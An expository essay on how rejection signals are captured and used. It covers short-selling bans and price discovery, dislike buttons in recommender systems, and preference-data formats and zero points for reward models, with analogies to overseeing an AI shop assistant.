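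Diamond and Verrecchia also warn against treating the last recorded price as current. When nobody trades, that price is still 0.50, although the dealers' estimate has fallen to 0.375. A researcher who relies on it will think the market was too optimistic, when nobody could still have sold at 0.50. An overseer would make the same mistake by relying on an assistant's last approval rating after reviewers had stopped responding to its replies.

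The model's traders do not mind risk. Bai and colleagues add traders who do, and find that a ban then has two opposing effects on the price. It stops some people from shorting to protect themselves against other losses, which raises the price. It also leaves uninformed traders less certain about what the share is worth, so they demand a lower price for holding it. If informed traders had a lot of bad news to reveal, the second effect can outweigh the first and make shares cheaper. An overseer who cannot hear objections might similarly trust all of an assistant's replies less, including the good ones.

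### What happened when regulators banned short selling

During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many regulators banned short selling to try to stop share prices from collapsing. The bans started and ended on different dates, and some covered only banks and other financial companies. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) uses these differences to estimate the bans' effects, with daily data on 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009.

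The bans did not support prices outside the United States. Beber and Pagano compared financial shares under a ban with exempt shares in the same country and found that the banned shares did no better. In one analysis that matched each banned share with a similar exempt one, the milder kind of ban was associated with lower returns. US financial shares rose relative to others, but the government announced a rescue of the banks at about the same time. Beber and Pagano cite another study in which shares added to the US ban list later did not rise in this way.

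Prices reflected bad news more slowly under short-selling bans. If a price already reflects all available information, its past movements should not help predict its next one. Beber and Pagano tested this for each share and found that prices were consistent with unpredictable movement for 53% of shares without a ban and 39% of shares with one. Prices under a ban also took longer to catch up with movements in the wider market and, as Diamond and Verrecchia predicted, the extra delay was larger when the market had fallen than when it had risen.

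Trading also became more expensive. Dealers buy shares at a slightly lower price than they sell them for, and the gap, called the spread, averaged about 4% of the price in this sample. Across all countries, the strictest bans were associated with spreads 1.98 percentage points wider. That figure probably overstates the bans' effect, because spreads were rising everywhere during the crisis. When Beber and Pagano compared banned and exempt shares in the same countries on the same days, spreads on the banned shares were 0.46 points wider. That is still a substantial cost for a policy that failed to raise prices. Christopher Cox, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had announced the American ban in September 2008. By the end of December he thought its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

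The bans did less damage where pessimists had another outlet. For some shares, traders could still buy options that can pay off if the price falls, because the bans did not cover them. The strictest bans widened spreads about three times as much for shares without options as for shares with them. Similarly, an overseer who removes a reject button may lose less if reviewers can still write objections in a comment box.

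All of this evidence is weakened by the fact that regulators imposed the bans when markets were already in trouble. The trouble itself may have caused some of the slow price adjustment and wide spreads. Beber and Pagano tried to allow for this by predicting bans from earlier signs of stress in each country's banks. Their result for spreads held up. They again found no effect on share prices, but they advise more caution about that result because the predictors worked less well there.

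The lack of an effect on prices fits Diamond and Verrecchia better than Miller, since everyone knew about the bans and could adjust. But it could also mean that the two effects Bai and colleagues describe cancelled out. Two of the earlier studies that Beber and Pagano review did find overpricing, one of the New York Stock Exchange between 1926 and 1933 and one of Hong Kong.

### Short sellers on ordinary days

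Evidence from calmer periods avoids the problem of crisis timing. An early study from 1978, which Diamond and Verrecchia cite, examined recommendations that stock analysts gave privately to clients before the *Wall Street Journal* published them. Sell recommendations moved prices less than buy recommendations while only the clients had them, but more once the newspaper published them. Clients who heard that a share was overpriced could easily act on the advice only if they already owned the share.

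In *Short Selling and the Price Discovery Process*, Boehmer and Wu (2013) used daily records of short selling in about 1,361 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2005 to 2007. Short sales made up close to 20% of trading. For each company, they estimated how far the prices of individual trades briefly strayed from the best available estimate of the share's value. These errors were smaller on days that followed more short selling. Compared with no short selling, a typical amount was associated with a reduction equal to about 20% of the typical error.

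Boehmer and Wu also studied share prices after companies announced their profits. When profits are disappointing, prices tend to keep drifting down for weeks, which means they did not fall far enough at first. Among the quarter of announcements with the worst surprises, this drift disappeared when short selling had risen by more than the median amount just after the news. Boehmer and Wu found no sign that short sellers made large price falls worse.

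These are correlations, and short sellers choose which shares to trade. They may prefer companies whose prices would be accurate anyway, for example because the shares are easy to borrow. Boehmer and Wu made this explanation less likely by relating each day's accuracy to the previous day's short selling, and by allowing for company size, trading volume, the number of analysts and other differences. A trial in which someone other than the short sellers decided which shares were easy to short would be stronger evidence.

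The SEC ran something close to that under a programme called Regulation SHO. US rules had long prevented traders from shorting a share while its price was falling, and the SEC suspended these price tests for a selected group of companies. According to Boehmer and Wu, it wanted to study how relatively unrestricted short selling affected volatility, the accuracy of prices and the ease of trading. Beber and Pagano report that studies of the suspension or removal of such tests found no significant effect on share prices.

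That result is only weak evidence against Miller, because the old rule delayed short sales without forbidding them. *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) found that short sales made up more than 12.9% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004, while the price tests were in force. Removing a restriction that stopped few pessimists would not change prices much under either theory. The trial's findings about less direct effects, such as how companies invest, need particular care, because if researchers test a hundred unrelated outcomes on the same companies at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance.

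Boehmer and colleagues' study also shows that short sellers, as a group, had information about the shares they bet against. The shares they shorted most did worse over the next 20 trading days than those they shorted least, by an average of 1.16% after adjusting for risk. When the short sellers were institutions, such as investment funds, the gap was 1.43%. Short sellers who were merely more pessimistic than other traders would not have predicted which shares would do worse. Markets that exclude short sellers therefore lose some information.

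### Laboratory markets

In an experiment, the researcher knows what the asset is worth and decides who may short it. *The Effect of Short–Selling on the Aggregation of Information* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008) reports an experiment with 144 students, split into 12 sessions of 12. The students traded an asset worth 125, 375 or 525 units of play money, which they could exchange for cash. Before each round that counted, six students in the session received a clue. If the asset was worth 525, for example, three learned that it was not worth 125 and three that it was not worth 375. The two clues together revealed the value, but no student received both. In half the sessions nobody could short, and in the other half each student could short up to ten units.

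| What the asset was worth | Average final price without short selling | Average final price with short selling |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 346 | 283 |
| 375 | 384 | 381 |
| 525 | 423 | 389 |

Short selling brought the price of the worst asset closer to its value but moved the price of the best asset further away. Veiga and Vorsatz conclude that short selling helps when an asset is overpriced and harms when it is underpriced. The table also supports a more favourable view of short selling. The three values were equally common, so the asset was worth 342 on average. The average final price was 384 without short selling, about 43 too high, and 351 with it, only 9 too high. The gap between the prices of the best and worst assets also widened from 77 to 106, so prices distinguished them better, although both gaps were much smaller than the true difference of 400.

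The overpricing without short selling is hard to reconcile with Diamond and Verrecchia's argument. All the students knew the rules, yet they did not lower their bids enough to make up for the missing pessimists. Plentiful cash may explain part of the overpricing, since each student had a loan of 25,000 units to trade with. Haruvy and Noussair (2006), in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, argue that prices in such experiments depend on the cash available for purchases as well as on the limits to short selling. In their experiments, looser limits on short selling lowered prices but did not make them follow the asset's value.

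*The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices* (2019) compares four kinds of experimental market, in which traders could short, borrow money to buy, do both or do neither. Average overpricing tended to be lower where traders could short, as in the other experiments, but prices varied so much between markets of the same kind that none of the differences was statistically significant.

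The experiments support the direction of the effect Miller predicted more strongly than the crisis bans do. Professional dealers have years to learn what silence means and lose money if they misjudge it, while students in a 90-minute session have less practice and less at stake. An overseer who has never thought about why her reviewers are silent may be more like the students.

### From traders to reviewers

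This applies more to the shop if its reviewers differ in information than if they differ in taste. Suppose ten reviewers read the reply that gives the returns limit as 45 days, and nine press the thumbs-up. If they are judging whether the reply sounds friendly, the overseer can reasonably conclude that nine people in ten like its tone, and a reject button would add little. But if they are judging whether it is correct, the tenth may be the only one who has read the policy. Her silence then matters more than the nine approvals, but the overseer can't tell that from the record.

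Markets handle this case better than approval counts do. Diamond and Verrecchia's model assumes an unlimited supply of informed traders who all have the same information. Half of them own the share and can sell it even under a ban, so their information eventually reaches the price and the ban only delays it. If only one reviewer at the shop knows the limit, more approvals from the others will not reveal it, so without a reject button that knowledge can be lost permanently.

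The overseer also has to adjust how she interprets feedback to suit the channel. If people can only give a thumbs-up, she should lower her opinion of a reply that many read and few approved. The usual way of training a reward model on favourites doesn't make this adjustment. Dealers make a similar mistake when they forget about a short-selling ban and treat a worrying absence of trades as ordinary.

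Reviewers' rejections may not be as well informed as short sales. Short sellers pay a fee and can lose more than the share was worth when they sold it, which discourages people who are guessing. A thumbs-down costs nothing, so a much higher proportion of rejections may be careless or mischievous. Asking reviewers to bet would give them something to lose, but a bet against a reply may never pay out if the overseer withdraws the reply because of it. A short sale also doesn't stop anyone from buying the share, so studies of short selling don't show how many rejections should block a reply from reaching the customer.

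## What do dislike buttons tell recommender systems?

Recommender systems are programs that choose which videos, posts or products each user sees. They give almost everybody a veto channel that, unlike short selling, doesn't require risking money. A YouTube or TikTok user can mark a video "Not interested" in a few taps. The rejection is usually advisory, because the platform decides how much it changes what the user sees next.

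### What a missing click means

Recommenders learn mostly from clicks, likes, purchases and viewing time. Training also requires examples of things a user does not want. Without recorded dislikes, developers often treat items the user has never clicked on as unwanted. As Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Before Sampling*, the user may never have seen those items.

Rajpal and colleagues had customer-support records for nine business products, showing which offers each customer received and whether she bought the product within 30 days. They could therefore identify some customers who had received an offer and not bought the product in that time. Among customers with known outcomes, they looked for patterns associated with fewer purchases, such as a low account balance together with small deposits, and used these patterns to predict who else would refuse. On held-out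 cases, 94.9% of the predicted refusals were correct. But a customer who turns down an offer may be indifferent to the product rather than dislike it.

### Dislikes are not likes in reverse

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CONREC* that developers can't find unwanted items by taking the bottom of a model's ranking of what each user likes, because people are neutral about most of the things they don't like. The model would put fishing tackle at the bottom for a shopper who never buys it, though she doesn't mind seeing it. The items that annoy her may be much closer to what she buys, such as bulky shoes when she wants slim ones.

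Their evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. An existing model predicted users' next dislikes from their past dislikes, and its hit rate fell by 45% when the researchers also gave it the users' likes. If dislikes were simply likes in reverse, adding the likes should have helped. However, the lists of likes were generally at least five times as long, and Chen and colleagues think they drew the model's attention away from the dislikes. Their own system, CoNRec, therefore trains first on the last three days of dislikes, then on all dislikes, and adds the likes last.

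The record of dislikes also depends on what the site shows. Taobao tends to filter out the kinds of items a user has repeatedly rejected, so her next dislike is usually of something else. Only 7% of next dislikes fell in the user's most disliked category. Similarly, if the overseer at the shop stopped the assistant from answering questions about refunds, rejections of refund replies would disappear from the record, even though the assistant had not become any better at writing them.

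### How rarely people object

Most users hardly ever press a dislike button. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, in spring 2022. Only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any video. Within that group, 60% objected to fewer than one in a thousand videos they saw, and 96% to fewer than one in a hundred. The median user in this group saw 4,623 videos, so one in a thousand would have meant four or five objections in the month. Including the users who never objected, about 88% of all users objected to fewer than one video in a thousand.

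Many YouTube users don't know about some of the buttons for rejecting recommendations. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 users in the United States. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimated that 94% of American adults who used YouTube knew about the "Dislike" button, 56% about "Not interested" and 35% about "Don't recommend channel". Of those who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% had used it to get rid of them.

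Objecting also takes effort, and on Kuaishou it takes several steps. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, tested a one-click "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for volunteers with only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much. It became significant, at 50 against 23, when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. Excluding people based on how much feedback they gave makes this weaker evidence than a simple randomised comparison, but the rate was roughly twice as high with the button either way. Even the lower rates are far above Kuaishou's, probably because people who join a study of unwanted videos are keener to complain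 than most.

Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, cite earlier research showing that few users volunteer explicit feedback and that those who do tend to be more expressive. They also interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, who often tried to steer their recommendations without pressing a dislike button. Some quickly skipped videos they disliked. But users may also skip videos they normally enjoy because they want more variety. Counting every skip as a dislike therefore collects feedback from more people, but sometimes records a dislike where there was none.

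### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

Two studies from 2022 reached very different conclusions about whether YouTube's buttons work. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), published in September, reports the results of a Mozilla project with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. Research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos and judged whether a video YouTube recommended was too similar to one the same volunteer had rejected earlier.

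In August 2022, Liu and colleagues ran 140 automated YouTube accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as atheism or right-wing politics, which led YouTube to recommend more videos on that topic. The account then repeated one kind of action 40 times. The researchers measured how many of the top ten recommendations on its homepage were still about the topic.

| Action | Mozilla: unwanted recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: change in the topic's share of the homepage |
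|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | Down 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | Down 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | Down 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | Down 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| Nothing | Comparison group | Up 32% |

Mozilla concluded that none of the buttons was really effective, but Liu and colleagues found that "Not interested" clearly worked best, reducing the average share of unwanted videos on the homepage from 28.5% to 3.5%.

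The number of rejections explains much of the gap. The automated accounts rejected the same topic up to 40 times in a row and watched nothing else between rejections. Mozilla's volunteers chose what to reject and how often, and may have kept watching similar videos. The difference is especially clear for deletions from the watch history. An account that watched 40 videos and deleted 40 had erased nearly all the evidence of its interest, while a person who removes one video usually leaves a long history behind.

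The studies also measured different things. Mozilla counted recommendations both on the homepage and in the sidebar beside a playing video, and found that the buttons had less effect in the sidebar. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in the sidebar for any button. Their homepage figures come from only five accounts for each combination of topic and action.

The difference in how the two studies ranked the buttons is harder to explain. After 40 rounds of "Don't recommend channel", blocked channels supplied at most 2% of the homepage, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24%. Mozilla's volunteers may more often have objected to a particular channel rather than a topic, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Mozilla found the channel button the most effective even against similar videos from other channels.

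Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, reports that the rates behind Mozilla's percentages were 39% without feedback and 22% with "Don't recommend channel". These rates apply only to pairs that Mozilla selected for checking because they were likely to be similar. Across all recommendations, Mozilla estimated a rate of only about 2.3% for the control group.

An ordinary user's experience is probably closer to Mozilla's result, since few people reject 40 videos in a row. The automated accounts show that YouTube could remove most of a topic from the homepage when it received a consistent signal.

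### TikTok in 2026

The most detailed recent audit is of TikTok, where users can find "Not Interested" in the share menu or by long-pressing a video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained automated accounts to receive many videos on a topic, then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts so they could compare accounts with the same history that then responded differently.

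In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The "Not Interested" accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the rejection outweighed the sign of interest. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

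Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happened when accounts stopped objecting to a topic and started watching it again. After a period of skipping, cooking videos came back in all five runs, fitness videos in four and betting videos in two. Topics came back less often after "Not Interested". These results don't show that the effect of a rejection fades on its own, because the accounts had given TikTok new evidence of interest. Whether the old rejection should still count depends on whether the user has changed her mind or is giving in to a habit she wanted to break, and viewing records look the same in both cases.

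Audit results go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the situation had changed significantly when researchers tried to repeat earlier audits three years later. Small differences in how the simulated users behaved could also change the results. The 2022 YouTube figures may no longer be accurate.

### How a dislike enters training

An audit shows only a recommender's output. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) explain how they incorporated dislikes into a Google recommender that serves billions of users on a short-form content platform. A first model retrieves hundreds of candidates from an enormous catalogue, and later stages rank them and choose which to show.

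The retrieval model condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, $s$, and gives each item $y$ a probability $p(y \mid s)$ of being the right recommendation. Ordinary training uses only items with positive feedback and adjusts the model to make them more probable. Since the probabilities add up to one, all other items become less probable, but a disliked item loses no more probability than an unseen item with the same score.

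Wang and colleagues added a second term for items with negative feedback. Training now minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{positive}} r_i \log p(y_i \mid s_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{negative}} w_i \log\bigl(1 - p(y_i \mid s_i)\bigr),$$

where the weights $r_i$ and $w_i$ set how much each piece of feedback counts. If the model gives a disliked video a probability of 0.2, the penalty is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ times its weight. At a probability of 0.001 the penalty is only about 0.001, so training mostly leaves the video alone.

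Reusing the first term with a negative weight would be simpler, but it can make training unstable. It amounts to minimising $\log p$ for disliked items, and $\log p$ has no lower limit. Its slope is $1/p$, which is 1,000 at a probability of 0.001, so the instability can come from a video that the model would hardly ever recommend. The slope of the new term at the same point is about 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the change on live users. On the homepage, the rate of dislikes fell by 2.44% compared with a model that did not use dislikes, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. Letting the model see past dislikes without training on them lowered the dislike rate by only 0.34%, too little to distinguish from chance. Dislikes might also have fallen because users had given up on the button, but the number of users who dismissed recommendations, which the new training did not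 use, fell by 2.05% too.

In a separate test, they trained on skipped videos, which are far more common than dislikes. A measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and the number of people who used the platform for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%.

These improvements are small, although the retrieval model itself changed a great deal. Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a user watched a series of items and either disliked the last one or did not. With the old model, the dislike made no difference to the next recommendations. With the new one, a dislike reduced recommendations from the same creator by 64%. The effect on real users was smaller partly because later stages of the system already responded to dislikes. A dislike also comes too late to prevent the first unwanted video from a creator.

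### Contrasting likes with dislikes

Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, split each user's history into liked and disliked items. One part of their model learns to predict the next item the user will like, and another learns to predict the next item the user will dislike. Training also pushes the first part's predictions away from items the user disliked. Only the first part makes recommendations, but both parts share a numerical description of each item, so what the second part learns still affects the recommendations.

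Their results on Amazon toy reviews show what can go wrong when a recommender treats every purchase as a success. A standard model trained on whole histories was better at finding toys that customers would not rate highly. It placed a customer's next toy among its top ten recommendations 17.0% of the time if she did not go on to rate it highly, and 12.8% of the time if she did. The new model did so about 7% of the time for toys that were not rated highly and 11% for toys that were.

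Most of that improvement did not require learning from dislikes. A standard model trained only on the highly rated toys scored 10.0% and 6.4%, so leaving out the others removed most of the bad recommendations. The new model found fewer well-liked toys than the model trained on everything, but on a dataset of film ratings it found slightly more well-liked items than any of the standard models. The Amazon data counted any rating below five stars as negative, so "disliked" is too strong a word for some of those items.

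### A limit on unwanted recommendations

De Toni and colleagues use rejections to set a limit on how much unwanted material a recommender shows. Their method, conformal risk control, leaves the recommender as it is and removes items with scores below a threshold $\lambda$. To choose the threshold, they take $n$ users whose objections are already on record and calculate $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, the average share of recommendations that those users would have flagged. If the limit is $\alpha$, they choose the lowest threshold for which

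$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

If the limit is 1%, the observed share of flagged items has to be about 0.9% or less with 999 users, and zero with 99, because chance affects a small sample more. The expected share for a new user is then at most 1%, provided that she comes from the same population and that raising the threshold never increases the share. When the filter leaves too few items, the method adds videos that the user has already watched and did not flag.

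However, the limit covers only the items people flag. If they flag only one in ten of the videos they don't want, up to 10% of what they see could be unwanted without exceeding a 1% limit. A shop that promised to keep rejected replies below 1% would have the same problem if its reviewer skipped most of the replies.

### When anger counts as interest

A platform can collect a negative response to a post and count it in the post's favor. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus described the best-known case in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (*The Washington Post*, October 2021). From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. A post that made people angry could therefore reach more people than one they liked. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely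 to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020.

The angry face was an ambiguous veto because it did not show whether the reader wanted to see less of something. Someone who reacts angrily to a report of a crime may be angry at the criminal and glad to have read the report. Making the reaction's weight negative would have buried such posts. A "Not interested" button lets readers say more directly that they want to see less of something.

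Viewing time can mislead in a similar way. De Toni and colleagues found that Kuaishou users watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they flagged it. Some users didn't flag a video the first time they saw it but did when it appeared again. On average, they watched it for half a second the first time and almost 11 seconds the second. A recommender that relied on viewing time would have counted the second viewing as growing interest.

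### Collecting a rejection and acting on it

Rejections can fail to change a recommender system because it never receives them or because it does nothing with them. The first problem occurred with the Kuaishou users who never flagged anything and the YouTube users who didn't know about "Not interested". The second occurred with Google's old retrieval model, which did not use the dislikes that users were already giving. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, similarly complain that many platforms store written comments but do not use them for recommendations.

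Users can sometimes see that a system has not acted on their feedback. About 8% of the Kuaishou users who gave negative feedback later saw a video they had already flagged. In Mozilla's study, "Don't recommend channel" cut the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1% but did not eliminate it, although the label suggests a binding veto. Some of those users may have watched the channel again after rejecting it, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

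Acting on a rejection also requires deciding how broadly to apply it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who rejects horror films, commenting that they have too many jump scares and that she prefers psychological horror. Without the comment, a recommender might stop showing her horror altogether. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that models the reasons behind negative feedback on videos. When a platform deployed it, average viewing time rose by 6.2% and quick skips fell by 9.4%. The fall in skips is more relevant because viewing time is a poor measure of what people want.

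To find out which problem she has, an overseer can change only the rejection and see whether the output changes, as Wang and colleagues did in their simulations. At the shop, she could train two copies of the assistant on the same records, but include the rejections of the 45-day reply for only one of them. If both copies still offer customers 45 days, a more prominent reject button will not help until she changes how training uses rejections.

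## Which preference-data formats record that an output is unacceptable?

An overseer can't train an AI system on rejections if her data format doesn't record them. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, but reviewers can give their judgements in several other formats. The last column of the table shows whether each format lets a reviewer record that all four wrong replies about the kettle are unacceptable.

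| Format | What the reviewer can express | What the record leaves out | Can she reject all four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several | Her favourite | The order of the rest, and whether any is acceptable | No |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two is better, and sometimes by how much | Whether either is acceptable | No |
| Full ranking | The order of all the replies | Where in the order acceptability begins | No |
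| Best and worst | Her favourite and least favourite | The order of the middle ones, and whether any is acceptable | No |
| Graded rating | A level for each reply | Small differences between replies with the same grade | Only if some grade means "unacceptable" |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or rejection of each reply | The order, the degree and the reasons | Yes |
| Pairwise choice with "both bad" | A favourite, or rejection of both | Which rejected reply is less bad, and whether a losing reply was acceptable | Yes, two at a time |
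| Rule-violation label | Whether each reply breaks a listed rule | Faults that no rule covers, and differences in quality | Only if a rule covers the error |
| Written critique or edit | What is wrong and how to fix it | Often a clear verdict on whether the original was usable | Yes, if she says so |

### More detailed comparisons

A comparison can be detailed without showing whether any output is acceptable. *Are You Sure?* (2024) gives instructions for a language model to rank seven responses from best to worst. A full ranking shows which response is preferred in all 21 pairs, whereas choosing a favourite shows this for only six. The ranking still does not show whether the top response is fit to use.

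Asking for the best and the worst is quicker than asking for a full ranking. As Kiritchenko (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, explains, these two choices settle five of the six pairs among four items. If the shop's reviewer calls 45 days the best reply and a year the worst, only the order of 60 and 90 days remains unknown. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual formula for turning such choices into a score:

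$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times chosen best} - \text{times chosen worst}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, but every set contributes one "best" and one "worst", which cancel out, so zero is not a pass mark. The kettle replies would score 1, 0, 0 and −1, and four correct replies would get the same scores, so calling a reply the worst does not amount to a veto.

*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) combines a ranking with a cut-off that separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones. This would record both kinds of judgement, but in the paper's model each voter accepts at least one option, so the shop's reviewer would have to accept the 45-day reply.

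### Ratings and written reasons

Ratings can record whether an output is acceptable, but they don't always show which of two outputs is better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale and then said which they preferred. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Models that rate responses also produce ties. *IRPM* (2026) reports that one such model gave two different responses the same score 8.2% of the time, which fell to 0.47% when the researchers averaged eight scores for each response.

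A rating also has to mean the same thing across prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes this requirement as the main weakness of reward models that score responses one at a time.

A written critique can record the most, including the fact that the limit is 30 days, but developers still need a way to train on it. The HelpSteer2 annotators explained each preference in writing. A model trained to write such an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests how well a model chooses between two responses. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the better one. This is weak evidence against collecting reasons, because the test did not measure whether either response was acceptable, and the annotators were explaining preferences rather than rejections. An edit is harder to interpret,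 because the reviewer may have corrected a serious error or only polished a reply she would have accepted.

### Why comparisons have no zero point

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a reviewer prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

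Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of reviewers will prefer A, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. It makes the same prediction if A scores −5 and B scores −6, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons between these two responses therefore can't show whether both are good or both are bad, no matter how many are collected.

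The constant can also differ between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores a correct reply about refunds 5 and an incorrect one 4, while it scores a correct reply about opening hours 2 and an incorrect one 1. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off that accepts the correct reply about opening hours also accepts the incorrect one about refunds. A real reward model uses the same network for every prompt, which may keep its scores roughly comparable across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry formula does not require this.

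*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a further calibration step before anyone uses such scores to decide whether an output is safe enough. That step needs some data on acceptability. Converting every score to a probability with the same curve would still not fix the refunds and opening hours example, because the scores are in the wrong order across prompts.

Public leaderboards of AI models have the same gap. LMArena (2025), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, notes that only the differences between its scores are meaningful. It fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points so that scores from different months are comparable, but a score of 1,114 does not mean that a model's outputs are acceptable.

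### Adding a "neither" option

Economists use the term "outside option" for choosing none of the goods on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply the idea to reward models by letting the reviewer reject all the responses and giving that choice a score of zero. If the responses have scores $R_1, \dots, R_J$, then

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}.$$

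The two pairs of scores that were indistinguishable before now make very different predictions:

| Scores of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither | Share preferring A among those who choose a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 73% |
| −5 and −6 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 73% |

When reviewers can choose "neither", adding a constant to every response's score changes the predicted rate of "neither", so the data determine the scores completely. Each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often reviewers choose it to how often they choose "neither". If 40% choose the response and 20% choose "neither", its score is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

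Rho and Lee treat a response as acceptable if its score is above zero. At zero, a reviewer who saw only that response would be as likely to reject it as to accept it. A company that wanted nine in ten reviewers to accept a response would need a cut-off of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. The standard can also vary with the prompt, because Rho and Lee expect people to tolerate small errors in a creative piece that they would reject in a factual answer.

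Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A small language model wrote continuations, and a program that detects positive sentiment, with random noise added to its output, replaced the human reviewers. They trained the reward model on 10,000 simulated choices, where the options were two continuations and "neither". They then used the reward model to select the best of several new drafts, and counted how often it approved a selected draft that was unacceptable.

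These false approvals rose from 104 with one draft per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected drafts improved. When a prompt is hard and nearly every draft is bad, writing more drafts gives the reward model more chances to overrate one of them. Even a reward model with a proper zero therefore needs a stricter cut-off when it chooses from more drafts. Rho and Lee set the cut-off $\tau_N$ for $N$ drafts so that

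$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0),$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of drafts for hard prompts that score $x$ or less. If 90% of them score zero or less, the cut-off for 16 drafts is the score that 99.3% of drafts fail to exceed. The best of 16 then has the same 10% chance of passing as a single draft had at zero. Checking 16 drafts first, and writing another 16 only if none passed, reduced false approvals to 63 and lowered the average true quality score only from 0.486 to 0.466.

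This was a favourable test, because the simulated reviewers chose exactly as the formula assumes. *ZeroPoint* (2026) adds some evidence from a different task, in which a model decides which of several listed options fits a text. A fixed zero helped the model decide when to choose none of the options, but not which one to choose. In the released version, this advantage was small, and most of the benefit came from including training examples in which no option fitted. Collecting "neither" cases may therefore matter more than the exact formula.

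### What can move the zero

An overseer can accidentally shift the zero when cleaning data. Suppose she thinks the dataset contains too many rejections and deletes half of the "neither" records at random. Every other choice then looks twice as common relative to rejection, which raises all the scores by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A response with a true score of −0.5 would now seem acceptable. Rho and Lee advise against this rebalancing and suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the model writing the responses needs to improve. Deleting all the rejections, as NVIDIA did with its HelpSteer data, leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry dataset with no zero.

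NVIDIA reserved the option "Neither response is valid" for egregious failures, so two mediocre answers might fall short of what a shop would send and still not qualify for it. The HelpSteer2 form also had no option for equally good responses, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

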